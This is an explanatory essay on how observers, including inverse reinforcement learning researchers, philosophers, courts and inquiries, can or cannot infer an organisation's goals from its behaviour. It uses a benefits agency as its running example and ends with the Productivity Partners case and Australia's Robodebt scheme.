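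They conjecture, but have not proved, that the true account of a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones. A true account has to include the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so anyone who separates a person's goals from their errors has to make many choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

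The conjecture is less convincing for a well-run organisation. If the agency is a competent saver, the shortest program for its policy may be an instruction to save as much money as possible, followed by a list of costs. The sensible account is then about as short as the degenerate ones, but no shorter, because the same program can be used in the greedy account, where the agency wants to do whatever a saver would do.

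Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent account, because that account runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate accounts. But someone could then combine them, for example by describing the agency as indifferent about complete files and greedy about incomplete ones.

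### Goals that stay hidden when the planner is known

Most researchers in the field avoid these problems by assuming a particular planner. Even then, behaviour leaves much undetermined. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) count the unknowns in a standard model, which include the rewards, how much the agent cares about the future, and what it believes each action will lead to. For two situations and two actions, their formula gives 11 unknown numbers, while behaviour supplies only two, the probability of paying in each situation. Economists often remove many of the unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions match the real probabilities. This would be a poor assumption about an agency that never learns the outcome of its appeals.

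In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable when everything except the reward is known. One planner they study is *Boltzmann-rational*. It takes every action sometimes, but better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, and β sets how consistently the planner prefers better actions. They prove that two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ only in one or both of two ways.

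Different goals can produce the same behaviour if they value the possible outcomes of an action differently but give the action the same average value. Suppose half of all refused applicants appeal. One agency might value every refusal at −0.1. Another might value a refusal at 0.8 if the applicant gives up and at −1 if she appeals. That also averages −0.1, so the two agencies would behave identically.

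The other is *potential shaping*, which adds rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose the agency values a reward next month at 0.9 of the same reward now. It receives 0.9 for opening a file and a penalty of 1 for closing it a month later. When it opens the file, that penalty is worth −0.9, so the two cancel. If the file stays open longer, a penalty of 0.1 for each extra month keeps the balance. An observer therefore cannot tell from the agency's behaviour whether it likes having open files.

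Neither ambiguity matters while circumstances stay the same, because all the reward functions that fit then rank every possible policy in the same order. Either can matter a great deal once circumstances change. If free legal advice raises the appeal rate among refused applicants to three-quarters, the agency that minds appeals now values a refusal at (0.25 × 0.8) − 0.75 = −0.55, while the other still values it at −0.1. If paying is worth −0.5 to both, the first now prefers to pay and the other still prefers to refuse. Similarly, if a new budget rule makes the agency care only half as much about next month, the charge for closing a file no longer cancels the reward for opening one, so an agency with the extra rewards has a reason to open files for their own sake.

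Skalse and Abate score the difference between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, the maximum. They prove that if the consequences of actions change even slightly, some of the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour differ from each other by 1. An observer who assumes a perfect planner learns even less, because perfect behaviour usually shows which policies are best but not how the others rank.

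Observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can also reveal its rewards up to a constant, according to a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that Rawat and Rust report. This supports testing an agency under new conditions, but only if the observer has the right model of how the agency plans.

### Small errors about the planner

No observer has exactly the right planner for a person, let alone a ministry, and a modest error in the planner can lead the observer to infer the wrong goal. Suppose the agency cares only about money and values a pound next year at 90p now. Telephoning applicants would cost it £100 this year and save it £105 in appeals next year. The agency values that saving at £94.50, so it does not telephone. An observer who assumes that the agency values next year's pound at 99p calculates the saving as £103.95, and concludes that an agency interested only in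 money would telephone. Since it doesn't, the observer infers that it must want something else, perhaps to keep people from getting their benefits.

Skalse and Abate prove that such errors can mislead an observer under the usual planners and a wide class of others. Even a tiny error about how much the agent values the future, or about the consequences of its actions, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 away from the true one on their scale. These are worst cases, so they do not show that every inference goes badly wrong. A similar result about small errors in the observed policy relies on agents that are almost indifferent between all their options, and they acknowledge that such agents may be rare.

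Some errors about the planner are harmless. An observer who wrongly assumes that the planner is Boltzmann-rational will still identify the best policies if the real planner takes the best action most often in every situation and never rules any action out. An agency whose tired clerks make random slips meets this condition, but under hampered generosity the agency fails it, because it refuses incomplete claims as a rule even though paying them would serve its aim better. Errors about the planner are therefore most serious when an institution makes the same mistake every time.

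*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) suggests that even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. The paper assumes that the observer knows how well each outcome serves the agent's aim, and that the agent chooses perfectly and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in its present environment. In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. The observer must predict which it would choose for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure fixed. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the new treatment would succeed in 80% of these patients and the old one in 20%. Under the other, the new treatment would succeed in 40% and the old one in 80%. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment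 the system would choose.

Another complication is that an agency and its applicants respond to each other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies agents that interact in this way and shows that the behaviour of one pair may not be enough to recover the exact reward. The paper instead finds a reward function that would lead to nearly the same responses.

### Learning the planner where the goal is clear

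Observers can learn about a planner by watching it pursue a goal that nobody disputes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes research of this kind, including a study that estimated people's driving skill given that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. Rawat and Rust describe similar work on professional tennis players. Since a server wants to win the game, researchers can use the choice of serve to infer how likely the server thinks each serve is to succeed.

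The benefits agency also has tasks with an undisputed aim, such as paying its own staff. Suppose new employees often forget to submit a form, and the payroll office calls them and pays them on time. The agency then knows how to deal with a missing document, so it is harder to blame clumsiness for its treatment of applicants. If employees also go unpaid for months, clumsiness becomes a more likely explanation. This comparison assumes that the agency has much the same planner in both tasks, so it would prove little if a contractor with better software ran the payroll.

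### Quine, Davidson and charity

W. V. Quine described a similar problem about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. When a rabbit runs past, they say "gavagai". The linguist may translate this as "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", since whenever a rabbit is there, so are its parts. She could ask more questions, but she has to translate the answers too, and she can keep either reading by adjusting the rest of her translations. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers do and are disposed to do.

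Donald Davidson's reply, developed from 1973, starts from the fact that what people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe, much as a policy depends on both a reward function and a planner. Davidson held that to separate meaning from belief, an interpreter has to follow a *principle of charity* and assume that the speakers are largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true. If people say a sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter should take it to mean that it is raining, rather than assume that it means the sun is out and that they are always wrong. Davidson thought interpreters had no choice, because without this assumption they would have no reason to credit the speakers with beliefs at all.

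Charity excludes the reversed account, on which the agency is wrong about everything, and the indifferent account, on which it has no aims to be rational about. But charity about rationality does not exclude the greedy account, on which the agency is perfectly rational and wants exactly what it does. To exclude that account, an interpreter also has to assume something about which aims are plausible. The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity*, under which interpreters ascribe the beliefs and desires they would have themselves in the same circumstances. Few people can imagine wanting to refuse incomplete files for its own sake, so this principle counts against the greedy account.

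Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that people must share further assumptions, because they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, and behaviour and simplicity are not enough to produce this agreement. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that being angry is not a good state to be in. They think a complete list of such assumptions would be too complex to write by hand.

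### Whether charity carries over to organisations

People can interpret each other this way partly because they have similar minds. An observer who sees a man search his pockets outside a locked door knows what it is like to lose a key. Nobody knows what it is like to be a benefits agency, and its abilities and failings can be very different from a person's. It may process a million claims overnight but be unable to make a telephone call. It may also reject an applicant over a missing payslip that is in its archive. A clerk who did this with the payslip in her hand would be malicious or very confused, but in an agency it may only mean that two computer systems are not connected. An observer who applied the principle of humanity to the agency as if it were that clerk would wrongly infer malice or confusion.

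Charity can also support either reading, since the agency makes no mistakes under competent saving and has better motives under hampered generosity. Davidson's principle favours competent saving, because it requires interpreters to treat the agency as largely right. But an observer who always assumes that institutions know what they are doing will find a hidden purpose behind every persistent failure.

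Another difficulty is that an observer who interprets charitably assumes there is someone to interpret. This assumption is safe with people, but with an organisation it may be the point in dispute, and an observer determined to find a rational agent could find one in an office that only follows a fixed rule. The observer should therefore be ready to conclude that the agency has no aim of its own if every account that makes it largely rational needs a new excuse after each test.

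Still, observers have reason to apply some charity to organisations. The people who run them can usually say what they are doing in a language the observer understands, and organisations have to be right about some things to survive. A more reliable rule than general charity is to assume that an organisation is right where it would soon find out if it were wrong. The agency probably knows how much it spent last month, because the treasury would notice an error. It is much less likely to know how many of the people it refused were entitled, since most of them never write again. An observer can therefore assume that the agency's accounts are right without assuming the same of its judgements about applicants.

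### Looking inside

The theorem concerns only what a system does, so an observer who can see how it reaches its decisions has further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player named Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to win his affection by letting him take a large pot, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice were a computer program, an observer could check its code to see whether it calls when the cards suggest that it will win or when Bob's manner suggests that it will lose.

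Internal evidence can separate accounts of the benefits agency in the same way. If the agency is a competent saver, it should track what refusals and appeals cost, for example in a budget forecast that managers consult before they change the rules. Minutes might show the board rejecting a simpler form because too many people would qualify. If the agency is generous but hampered, it should have an estimate of how many people with incomplete files are entitled, and that estimate should be too low. Minutes might show the board approving the document rule because a report said that nine in ten incomplete claims were false. If the software only counts documents, and nobody has ever estimated costs or entitlement, that is evidence against both accounts.

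Researchers are beginning to examine AI systems this way. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyses 3,194 decisions by a language model moving through a simple grid, where the researchers know the best move at every step. They use probes, which read information from the model's internal activity, to estimate its beliefs about where things are. They can then ask whether a bad move came from a false belief, a mistaken preference, or a failure to act on sound beliefs and preferences. But they estimate the preferences from the model's moves, so they still need an assumption about how it chooses.

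Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading Alice's code helps only if the names in it mean what they seem to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might measure something else. An organisation's documents pose the same problem, and people may also have written them to mislead. A sceptic can even treat the minutes of a meeting as more behaviour, and ask what goal the agency had in producing them.

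An observer can partly resolve this doubt by checking what makes a number change and how the system uses it. Suppose the agency's software gives every claim a score labelled "risk of fraud". If the score rises when someone submits a forged payslip, and the program then asks for more evidence, the label is probably accurate. If forgeries don't affect the score but larger claims raise it, the score is closer to a measure of cost.

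## Limits set by a system's size and the observer's place in it

Looking inside the benefits agency helps only if an observer can get in and understand what is there. *Opacity* is whatever keeps an observer from learning how or why a system acts. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in computer programs that classify people, such as credit-scoring programs.

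### Secrecy, skill and scale

One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), an essay on Burrell's work, gives two reasons why Google hides the details of its search rankings: competitors would copy them, and website owners would use them to push their own pages up. Another source is lack of technical skill, since most people could not read a program's code even if its owners published it. The third is scale. Large teams patch programs together from older ones, and some programs learn their rules from billions of examples, so even an expert who can read every line may be unable to explain a particular result.

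Better access solves only the problem of secrecy. A court can order the agency to publish its code, or the state can appoint auditors to inspect it in confidence, as regulators inspect medicines. Someone who can't read the code needs training or an interpreter. If the program is too large to understand, the agency may have to replace it with a simpler one.

These differences may not matter to a refused applicant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) points out that secrecy and complexity both stop people from seeing that a decision rests on acceptable reasons. But the differences matter to an investigator, who could spend years in court winning access to a program that nobody can interpret.

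A system can also change before investigators understand it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. If a system can rewrite its own program while it runs, even skilled investigators may be unable to establish afterwards which code was running. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues more generally that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people studying them.

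### Following every step

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its relevant elements at that time, and *essentially* opaque to her if her nature prevents her from knowing them. Suppose the agency's software takes 40 steps to decide each of a million claims. Someone who checked one step a second for eight hours a day would need nearly four years to check them all. A hundred people could do it in two weeks, and another program could do it in minutes.

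Mathematicians have argued about whether such help counts. Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof of this result, the four-colour theorem, required a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that nobody could survey the proof, but Paul Teller replied that its authors had surveyed it with a computer's help.

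Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are relevant. A person can know them all if they are large stages, such as "check the documents", but not if they are single additions, though she may not need to. Beisbart also argues that knowing every step is not the same as understanding. In his example, a scientist named Susan has checked every calculation in a simulation but may still not see which earlier values made a later one large, or what would have happened if one calculation had gone differently.

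He therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why it produces its results. For example, one climate model predicted that the sea would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know in outline why the model gave this figure, because she knows its starting conditions and equations and has good evidence that the computer solved them correctly. But she would find it extremely hard to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. Questions about an agency's goals are hard in the same way, because they concern what it would do if its circumstances changed.

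### Hayek's limit

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the human brain can never fully explain its own workings. To explain something, he thought, a mind builds a model of it, which is a kind of classification, and an apparatus that classifies objects must be more complex than any of them. He concluded that no apparatus can fully explain itself or anything as complex as itself.

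Hayek uses counting to support the point about classification. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the apparatus classifies it, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of classes it can tell apart. A claim with ten yes-or-no properties comes under ten headings, but a machine that sorts such claims completely must respond differently to each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations.

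This count compares a single claim with all the claims the machine might have to record. A panel of ten switches scores 10 as an object, because it has ten yes-or-no properties. It scores 1,024 as an apparatus, because it has 1,024 settings and can record any one of that many claims. Yet an identical panel could record its settings, so the difference in scores does not show that an apparatus cannot represent its equal.

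Hayek's better argument is that a model must do more than record, because it has to represent how each part would behave in many other situations. A computer that simulates another of the same design needs extra memory and usually extra time. Hayek could fairly say that the extra memory makes it the more complex machine. But in that case people can get round the limit by adding memory. He came close to admitting this when he allowed that people who understood the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that predicted what a brain would do.

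The premise that explaining is modelling is plausible, but Hayek's conclusion concerns only *full* explanation. He distinguishes explaining a thing in detail from explaining the principle on which it works. We may know exactly how waves form and travel and still never predict the shape of the wave that will break at a given place and moment. Similarly, an observer of the benefits agency can't predict what every clerk will write on Tuesday, because each of its thousands of employees has a brain as complex as hers. But she may still be able to predict that refusals will rise if the board cuts the budget.

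*Granice wyjaśnienia* (2013) separately lists a further premise, that a complete explanation must include the apparatus that does the explaining. Hayek thought this led to an infinite regress, because a complete picture of the world would contain a picture of itself, which would contain another, and so on. But a description can cover itself without containing endless copies. Some programs, for example, print their own complete text by storing the text once and using it twice. And someone studying an agency from outside can leave her own brain out of the account.

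Feser (2013), in *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind*, sees an obvious parallel between Hayek's argument and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. The parallel does little to strengthen Hayek's case. Buechner (2009), in *Are the Gödel incompleteness theorems limitative results for the neurosciences?*, argues that the study of the brain may well escape such limits.

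### The law of requisite variety

People sometimes cite a result by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby for the same conclusion, although it is about control. Suppose tenants' rents go up by anything from £0 to £50 a week, in steps of £10, and the agency wants to leave every tenant equally well off. How well it can do depends on how many different top-ups it can pay. The table gives each tenant's weekly loss after the best available choice of top-up:

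| Rent rise | No top-up | Top-ups of £0 or £30 | Top-ups of £0, £20 or £40 | All six top-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 | £0 |
| £20 | £20 | £20 | £0 | £0 |
| £30 | £30 | £0 | £10 | £0 |
| £40 | £40 | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| £50 | £50 | £20 | £10 | £0 |
| Different outcomes | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Six disturbances and two responses leave at least 6/2 = 3 different outcomes, and three responses leave at least 6/3 = 2. This is Ashby's *law of requisite variety*. It holds whenever two different disturbances that meet the same response lead to different outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

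V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Here V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. K is buffering, which reduces variety without any response from the regulator, as when tenants' savings absorb a small rise.

The law implies that a minister with three possible instructions cannot correct a hundred different local failures one by one. She may still be able to understand them, because the law applies to keeping something steady, which understanding a system doesn't require.

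Successful control does not require much understanding either. Ashby and Roger Conant proved a related theorem in 1970, which people often shorten to the claim that every good regulator contains a model of what it regulates. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, the simplest regulator that performs as well as possible must be a simplified image of the system. For the rents, a list that pairs each rise with a top-up is enough, and the clerk who uses it doesn't need to know why rents are rising. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that even a thermostat contains a model in this sense.

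*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a newer version of the theorem, in which an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as information comes in. The observer does not have to interpret it that way, and a model simpler than the true environment may be more useful. An agency that keeps its spending steady therefore need not have an accurate picture of the people it pays.

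### When a summary is enough

The main reply to arguments from size is that prediction needs a good summary of a system, not a full copy. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer who knows the temperature and amount of air can calculate its pressure without tracking individual molecules. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about regulators, whose models have to capture a system's key functional elements and can't simply be copies of it.

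A summary works if the details it omits make no difference to what it predicts. Knowing only that two whole numbers are odd is enough to tell that their product is odd, but knowing only that two numbers are prime isn't enough to tell whether their sum is prime, since 2 + 3 = 5 is and 3 + 5 = 8 is not. Likewise, "the agency is trying to stay within its budget" is a good summary if the agency would respond to a court ruling in much the same way regardless of who was on the board or which office handled it.

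Describing a system by its goals fails when the description leaves out a detail that decides the outcome. If two factions on an agency's board are evenly matched, the agency's next policy may depend on who is ill on the day of the vote. In that case, an observer does better to study the factions than to assign the agency a goal.

Describing an institution by its goal can also fail when the errors of its parts do not average out as the motions of molecules do. Suppose clerks decide 10,000 claims from entitled people, and each claim independently has a one in ten chance of being wrongly refused. The number of wrongful refusals will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100, so "it tries to pay entitled people and misses a tenth of them" is an accurate summary. Now suppose one program decides all the claims, and has a one in ten chance of a fault that makes it refuse everybody. The expected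 number of wrongful refusals is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. Even an observer who knows the agency's aim well has to look for the fault to predict which it will be.

### Observers on the inside

An agency's employees know things that outsiders would struggle to learn, such as which rules everyone ignores. But each employee sees only part of the agency. Suppose a valid claim has to pass three offices, and each office wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid claims that reach it. Only about 73% of valid claims (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) get through. Staff in every office can truthfully report rejecting one valid claim in ten, while the agency as a whole rejects more than a quarter. Beisbart describes a similar difficulty with simulations built by experts from several fields, where expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole.

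An employee who wants to understand the whole agency may turn to its official account of itself, but the people who wrote it had their own purposes. Abiri describes how internet platforms write their rules in legal language, offer appeals and, in Meta's case, pay for a court-like Oversight Board, partly so that the public will accept their power. Such an account may still be true, and Abiri thinks these procedures can make decisions less arbitrary. An observer can test the account by checking whether successful appeals change later decisions or only the case under appeal.

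An observer's account can also change what it describes. If the agency's staff read that its real aim is to save money, some may take this as an instruction and others may set out to disprove it. Applicants who learn that the software rates files with five documents as more reliable will send five documents, and the number will no longer help to separate honest claims from false ones. Fear of such gaming is one motive for secrecy. A government may hide its test for tax fraud from everyone, including honest citizens, so that cheats cannot get around it.

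A forecast can still be accurate when people react to it. Suppose the agency would refuse 45% of claims next year if nobody published a forecast, but embarrassed managers will cut that rate by half a percentage point for every percentage point in a published forecast. If a forecaster publishes 45%, the managers will cut the rate to 22.5%. But a forecaster who knows how the managers react can publish 30%, and the rate will be 45 − 15 = 30%.

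A forecaster cannot publish a correct figure if the managers are determined to prove her wrong. Suppose they will refuse fewer than half of all claims if she predicts half or more, and more than half if she predicts fewer. Any figure she publishes will be false. She could still know the right figure and keep it in a sealed envelope, so the limit is only on what she can truthfully announce. An agency that tries to predict itself has the same problem, because its managers will read the prediction.

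### What more work could and could not reveal

Some facts about the agency are unknown only because nobody has checked. For example, an auditor can investigate a random sample of 1,000 refusals to estimate what share of refused applicants were entitled, and the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true share.

Other facts are too much for any one person to establish, but a team with instruments can do it. No one person could follow 40 million steps of software or remember what every office did with every claim. A team with a computer can do both if the agency has kept the records. If it hasn't, there may still be a fact about why the software refused a particular woman in March, but the evidence for it is gone. Even complete records don't guarantee an answer about goals, because they may fit several incompatible accounts.

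Sometimes a system has no intention for an observer to find. Suppose the agency adopted its document rule in 1985, when every payslip was on paper, and the rule asks for "the original". An applicant now sends an electronic payslip, and someone asks whether the agency intended to exclude her. If nobody has ever considered the question, and neither the rule's purpose nor the agency's procedures favour one answer, the agency had no intention either way, and more documents, a larger team and a faster computer would not uncover one. The board can decide what the rule will mean from now on, but that would give the agency a new intention rather than reveal an old one.

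## How courts, inquiries and intelligence analysts have judged an organisation's aims

A judge who tries a company for fraud must reach a verdict even when the evidence fits several accounts of what the company was trying to do. Fraud, like most serious crimes, requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act, so lawyers have had to decide how to establish the state of mind of a company, which has no brain. Inquiries into government failures and analysts who study foreign states face much the same problem.

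### Whose state of mind counts as the company's

American courts usually judge a company's intent by looking for a guilty employee. Under a rule called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), they treat the company as having the state of mind of any employee who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Diamantis, who proposed the corporate insanity defence, thinks this may have worked well enough when most firms were small. If a handful of people ran a business, finding out what one of them intended usually revealed what the business intended.

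The rule can make a large company guilty of a crime against itself, as when the lobbyist at Sun-Diamond Growers deceived his employer to help his friends. It can also fail to convict a company that plainly did wrong. In 1987 a British ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Prosecutors charged it with manslaughter, but the case failed because no single employee had been grossly negligent. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (2021) argues that the stronger the case for blaming the organisation itself, the less able the rule is to hold it liable.

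English courts have traditionally looked only at a company's *directing minds*, meaning the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior officers. This protects a company from liability for a rogue junior employee's crimes. But the people at the top of a large company seldom know what happens in it from day to day, and under this rule the company benefits from keeping them ignorant. The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant, in *Catching the corporate conscience*, quotes an earlier writer's complaint that the rule works best where it is needed least. It is most effective against small firms, whose owners are easy to prosecute anyway. Diamantis uses the ferry case against the American rule, but the prosecution took place in England and is at least as strong an argument against the English rule.

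Some American courts add up what different employees know and attribute the total to the organisation, as one did over the cash withdrawals that the Bank of New England failed to report. Diamantis points out that this works for knowledge because two things that people know can't contradict each other, whereas beliefs and intentions can. Suppose one teller intentionally pays a customer $5,500 and another teller later does the same. The bank may have intended to pay out $11,000, or only to pay $5,500 twice. A court can't determine which by adding up the tellers' intentions, although the bank's guilt could depend on it.

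Diamantis's own proposal is that juries infer a company's state of mind from its conduct as a whole, as they already do with a person. They would consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether managers took part, whether it had happened before, and what the company did when it found out. The ferry company could have defended itself by showing that it had several safety checks and disciplined anyone who skipped them. The three main rules give different results in the two cases:

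| Where the court looks | Ferry company | Sun-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Not guilty, because no employee was grossly negligent | Guilty, because the lobbyist intended the payments |
| Directing minds | Not guilty, because no senior officer was grossly negligent | Depends on whether the lobbyist was senior enough |
| Conduct as a whole | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |

Judging the conduct as a whole gives the most sensible results here, but Diamantis admits that nobody can state the rules jurors would use to reach them, and doubts that anybody ever will. He relies on experiments in which people ascribed intentions to groups as readily as to individuals. These experiments are evidence that jurors would find the task easy, but they do not show that jurors would get the answer right. He also treats the company's mind as a useful fiction, so his proposal concerns what a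 court should say about a company rather than whether the company really had the intention.

The legal scholar Pamela Bucy had earlier proposed asking whether a company's culture encouraged the crime. Australia's federal criminal code contains a version of this test. Diamantis objects that a culture is more like a character than an intention, and that people of good character sometimes commit crimes while people of bad character sometimes cause harm by accident. In one of Bucy's examples, a chain of pharmacies kept losing government money because it filled in its claims incorrectly. Two employees then falsified the claims without instruction from above. The company's long history of bad forms helped to cause the fraud, but Diamantis thinks it suggests that the company was stupid rather than criminal.

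### Systems intentionality

Bant also judges the company as a whole, but she gives the court something more definite to examine. Under her theory, *systems intentionality*, a corporation's systems, policies and practices show its state of mind. By a system she means a connected set of steps, such as a procedure for enrolling students, that leads to some result. In her view, the system embodies the company's intention as well as revealing it.

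In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant explains the idea with an example. Anyone watching a cook follow a cake recipe can tell she intends to make a cake and knows what flour is. If she produces pancakes instead, she may have made a mistake. But if she produces pancakes every day and serves them to customers, nobody will believe she is still trying to make a cake, whatever the recipe is called. The steps she leaves out and how she responds to the results are also evidence of what she intends.

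Bant applies this to Australian financial firms whose computers kept charging customers for life insurance after they had died. Executives told a royal commission they had not known about the problem, and some blamed old computer systems. Bant replies that a firm selling life insurance must know that its customers will die. If its program takes fees until somebody stops it, and nothing in the firm checks for deaths, the program is bound to charge customers who have died. She accepts that real errors happen, and in one case a court accepted that a coding mistake had led to wrongful fees. But she thinks a company that claims it made a mistake should have to produce evidence of it.

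### The college that removed its safeguards

Judges of the High Court of Australia discussed the theory in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*, decided in August 2024. Productivity Partners ran a college under a loan scheme in which the government paid students' fees to the college and the students owed the government the money. Agents recruited many of the students, and the college knew that some of them were unsuited to the course or did not realise they were enrolling. As safeguards, its staff telephoned recruits to check that they understood and wanted the course, and it withdrew students who had shown no sign of studying by the date their fees fell due. The college then dropped both safeguards. According to JWS's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, the consumer regulator alleged that about A$54 million of the college's revenue came from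 unwitting or unsuitable students.

All seven judges held that the college had broken a law against unconscionable conduct in business. They also held Mr Wills, its acting chief executive, liable because he knew the essential facts and took part. He did not have to know that a court would call the conduct unconscionable.

In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*, extracted at length in Hearsay, Justice Gordon adopted much of Bant's theory. She wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, that systems are inherently purposive, and that knowledge is often implicit in them. For example, some business models are profitable only if there are vulnerable customers to exploit. To increase its profit, the college had removed controls that it knew reduced the exploitation of students. She concluded that the court could and should infer the college's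 intention from the design of its system.

Justice Edelman was more cautious about what a company is, calling it a construct. He said courts usually have to find a person whose act or intention counts as the company's. But he recognised that if people in control of a company have authorised a system, the acts and intentions that arise from it can belong to the company directly, even if a machine carries them out. He compared this to Australian football, in which a team can score when an opponent knocks the ball through the goal, even though none of the team's own players has scored.

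Edelman also defined intention as choosing something as an end or as a means to an end. Someone who boards a plane to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place she wants to be. But she does not intend a result merely because she foresees it, even if she believes it is inevitable, though her foresight is evidence that she chose it.

If the college had dropped the telephone calls only to save the cost of making them, it would have foreseen that more unsuitable students would enrol, but their enrolment would have been a side effect. If it dropped the calls to collect fees from people they would have screened out, it intended to enrol those people, because enrolling them was how it raised revenue. The court could judge this college more easily than one that had never had safeguards, because the college had run its courses with them in place and knew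 what they prevented.

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, calls the case the start of a quiet revolution, but concedes that the court only partly endorsed her theory and that much depends on later judges. The law applied in the case expressly covers a "system of conduct", whereas most laws about fraud or dishonesty do not. Justices Gordon and Edelman both wrote in general terms, and Bant argues that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's reasoning, though she does not claim the same of the other three. The case also leaves open how high in a company a system must be authorised, since Edelman required the approval of senior people and Gordon did not emphasise it.

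The decision does not bind English courts, but Cheong argues in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that they have already begun to reason in a similar way without saying so. His examples are *Chandler*, *Vedanta* and *Okpabi*, in which people sued parent companies over asbestos in a subsidiary's factory, pollution from a Zambian copper mine and oil spills in Nigeria. The judges considered how the parent supervised its subsidiaries instead of looking for one guilty manager. These cases support the view that an organisation's procedures can make it responsible for harm, but because they concerned negligence, they are little help in deciding whether procedures can show that it meant to cause any.

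### Robodebt

Bant applies her theory most ambitiously to a government. In mid-2016 Australia introduced an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. The law based a person's benefit on their actual earnings in each fortnight. Robodebt instead divided their annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

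Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of the year and correctly receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging gives her an income of 26,000/26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the program calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights. It sends her a demand for 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but they are less likely to need benefits for part of it.

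The welfare agency had used averages before, mainly as a reason to look more closely at a case. Under Robodebt, the average was usually enough to establish a debt unless the person could disprove it. People had to find payslips, often years old, that nobody had told them to keep. The government added a penalty for those who failed to respond, including some who had moved house after leaving benefits and had no duty to report a new address. It also took money directly from tax refunds and removed a six-year limit on pursuing old debts.

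When the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, Justice Murphy said that about 433,000 people had received unlawful demands totalling at least A$1.76 billion. About 381,000 of them had paid. The government agreed to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw over A$1 billion in debt notices (Fraser and Stardust, 2025, *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*). The threat of liability in court stopped the scheme after tribunal rulings, news reports and two official investigations had failed to, although the settlement produced no binding ruling on the law.

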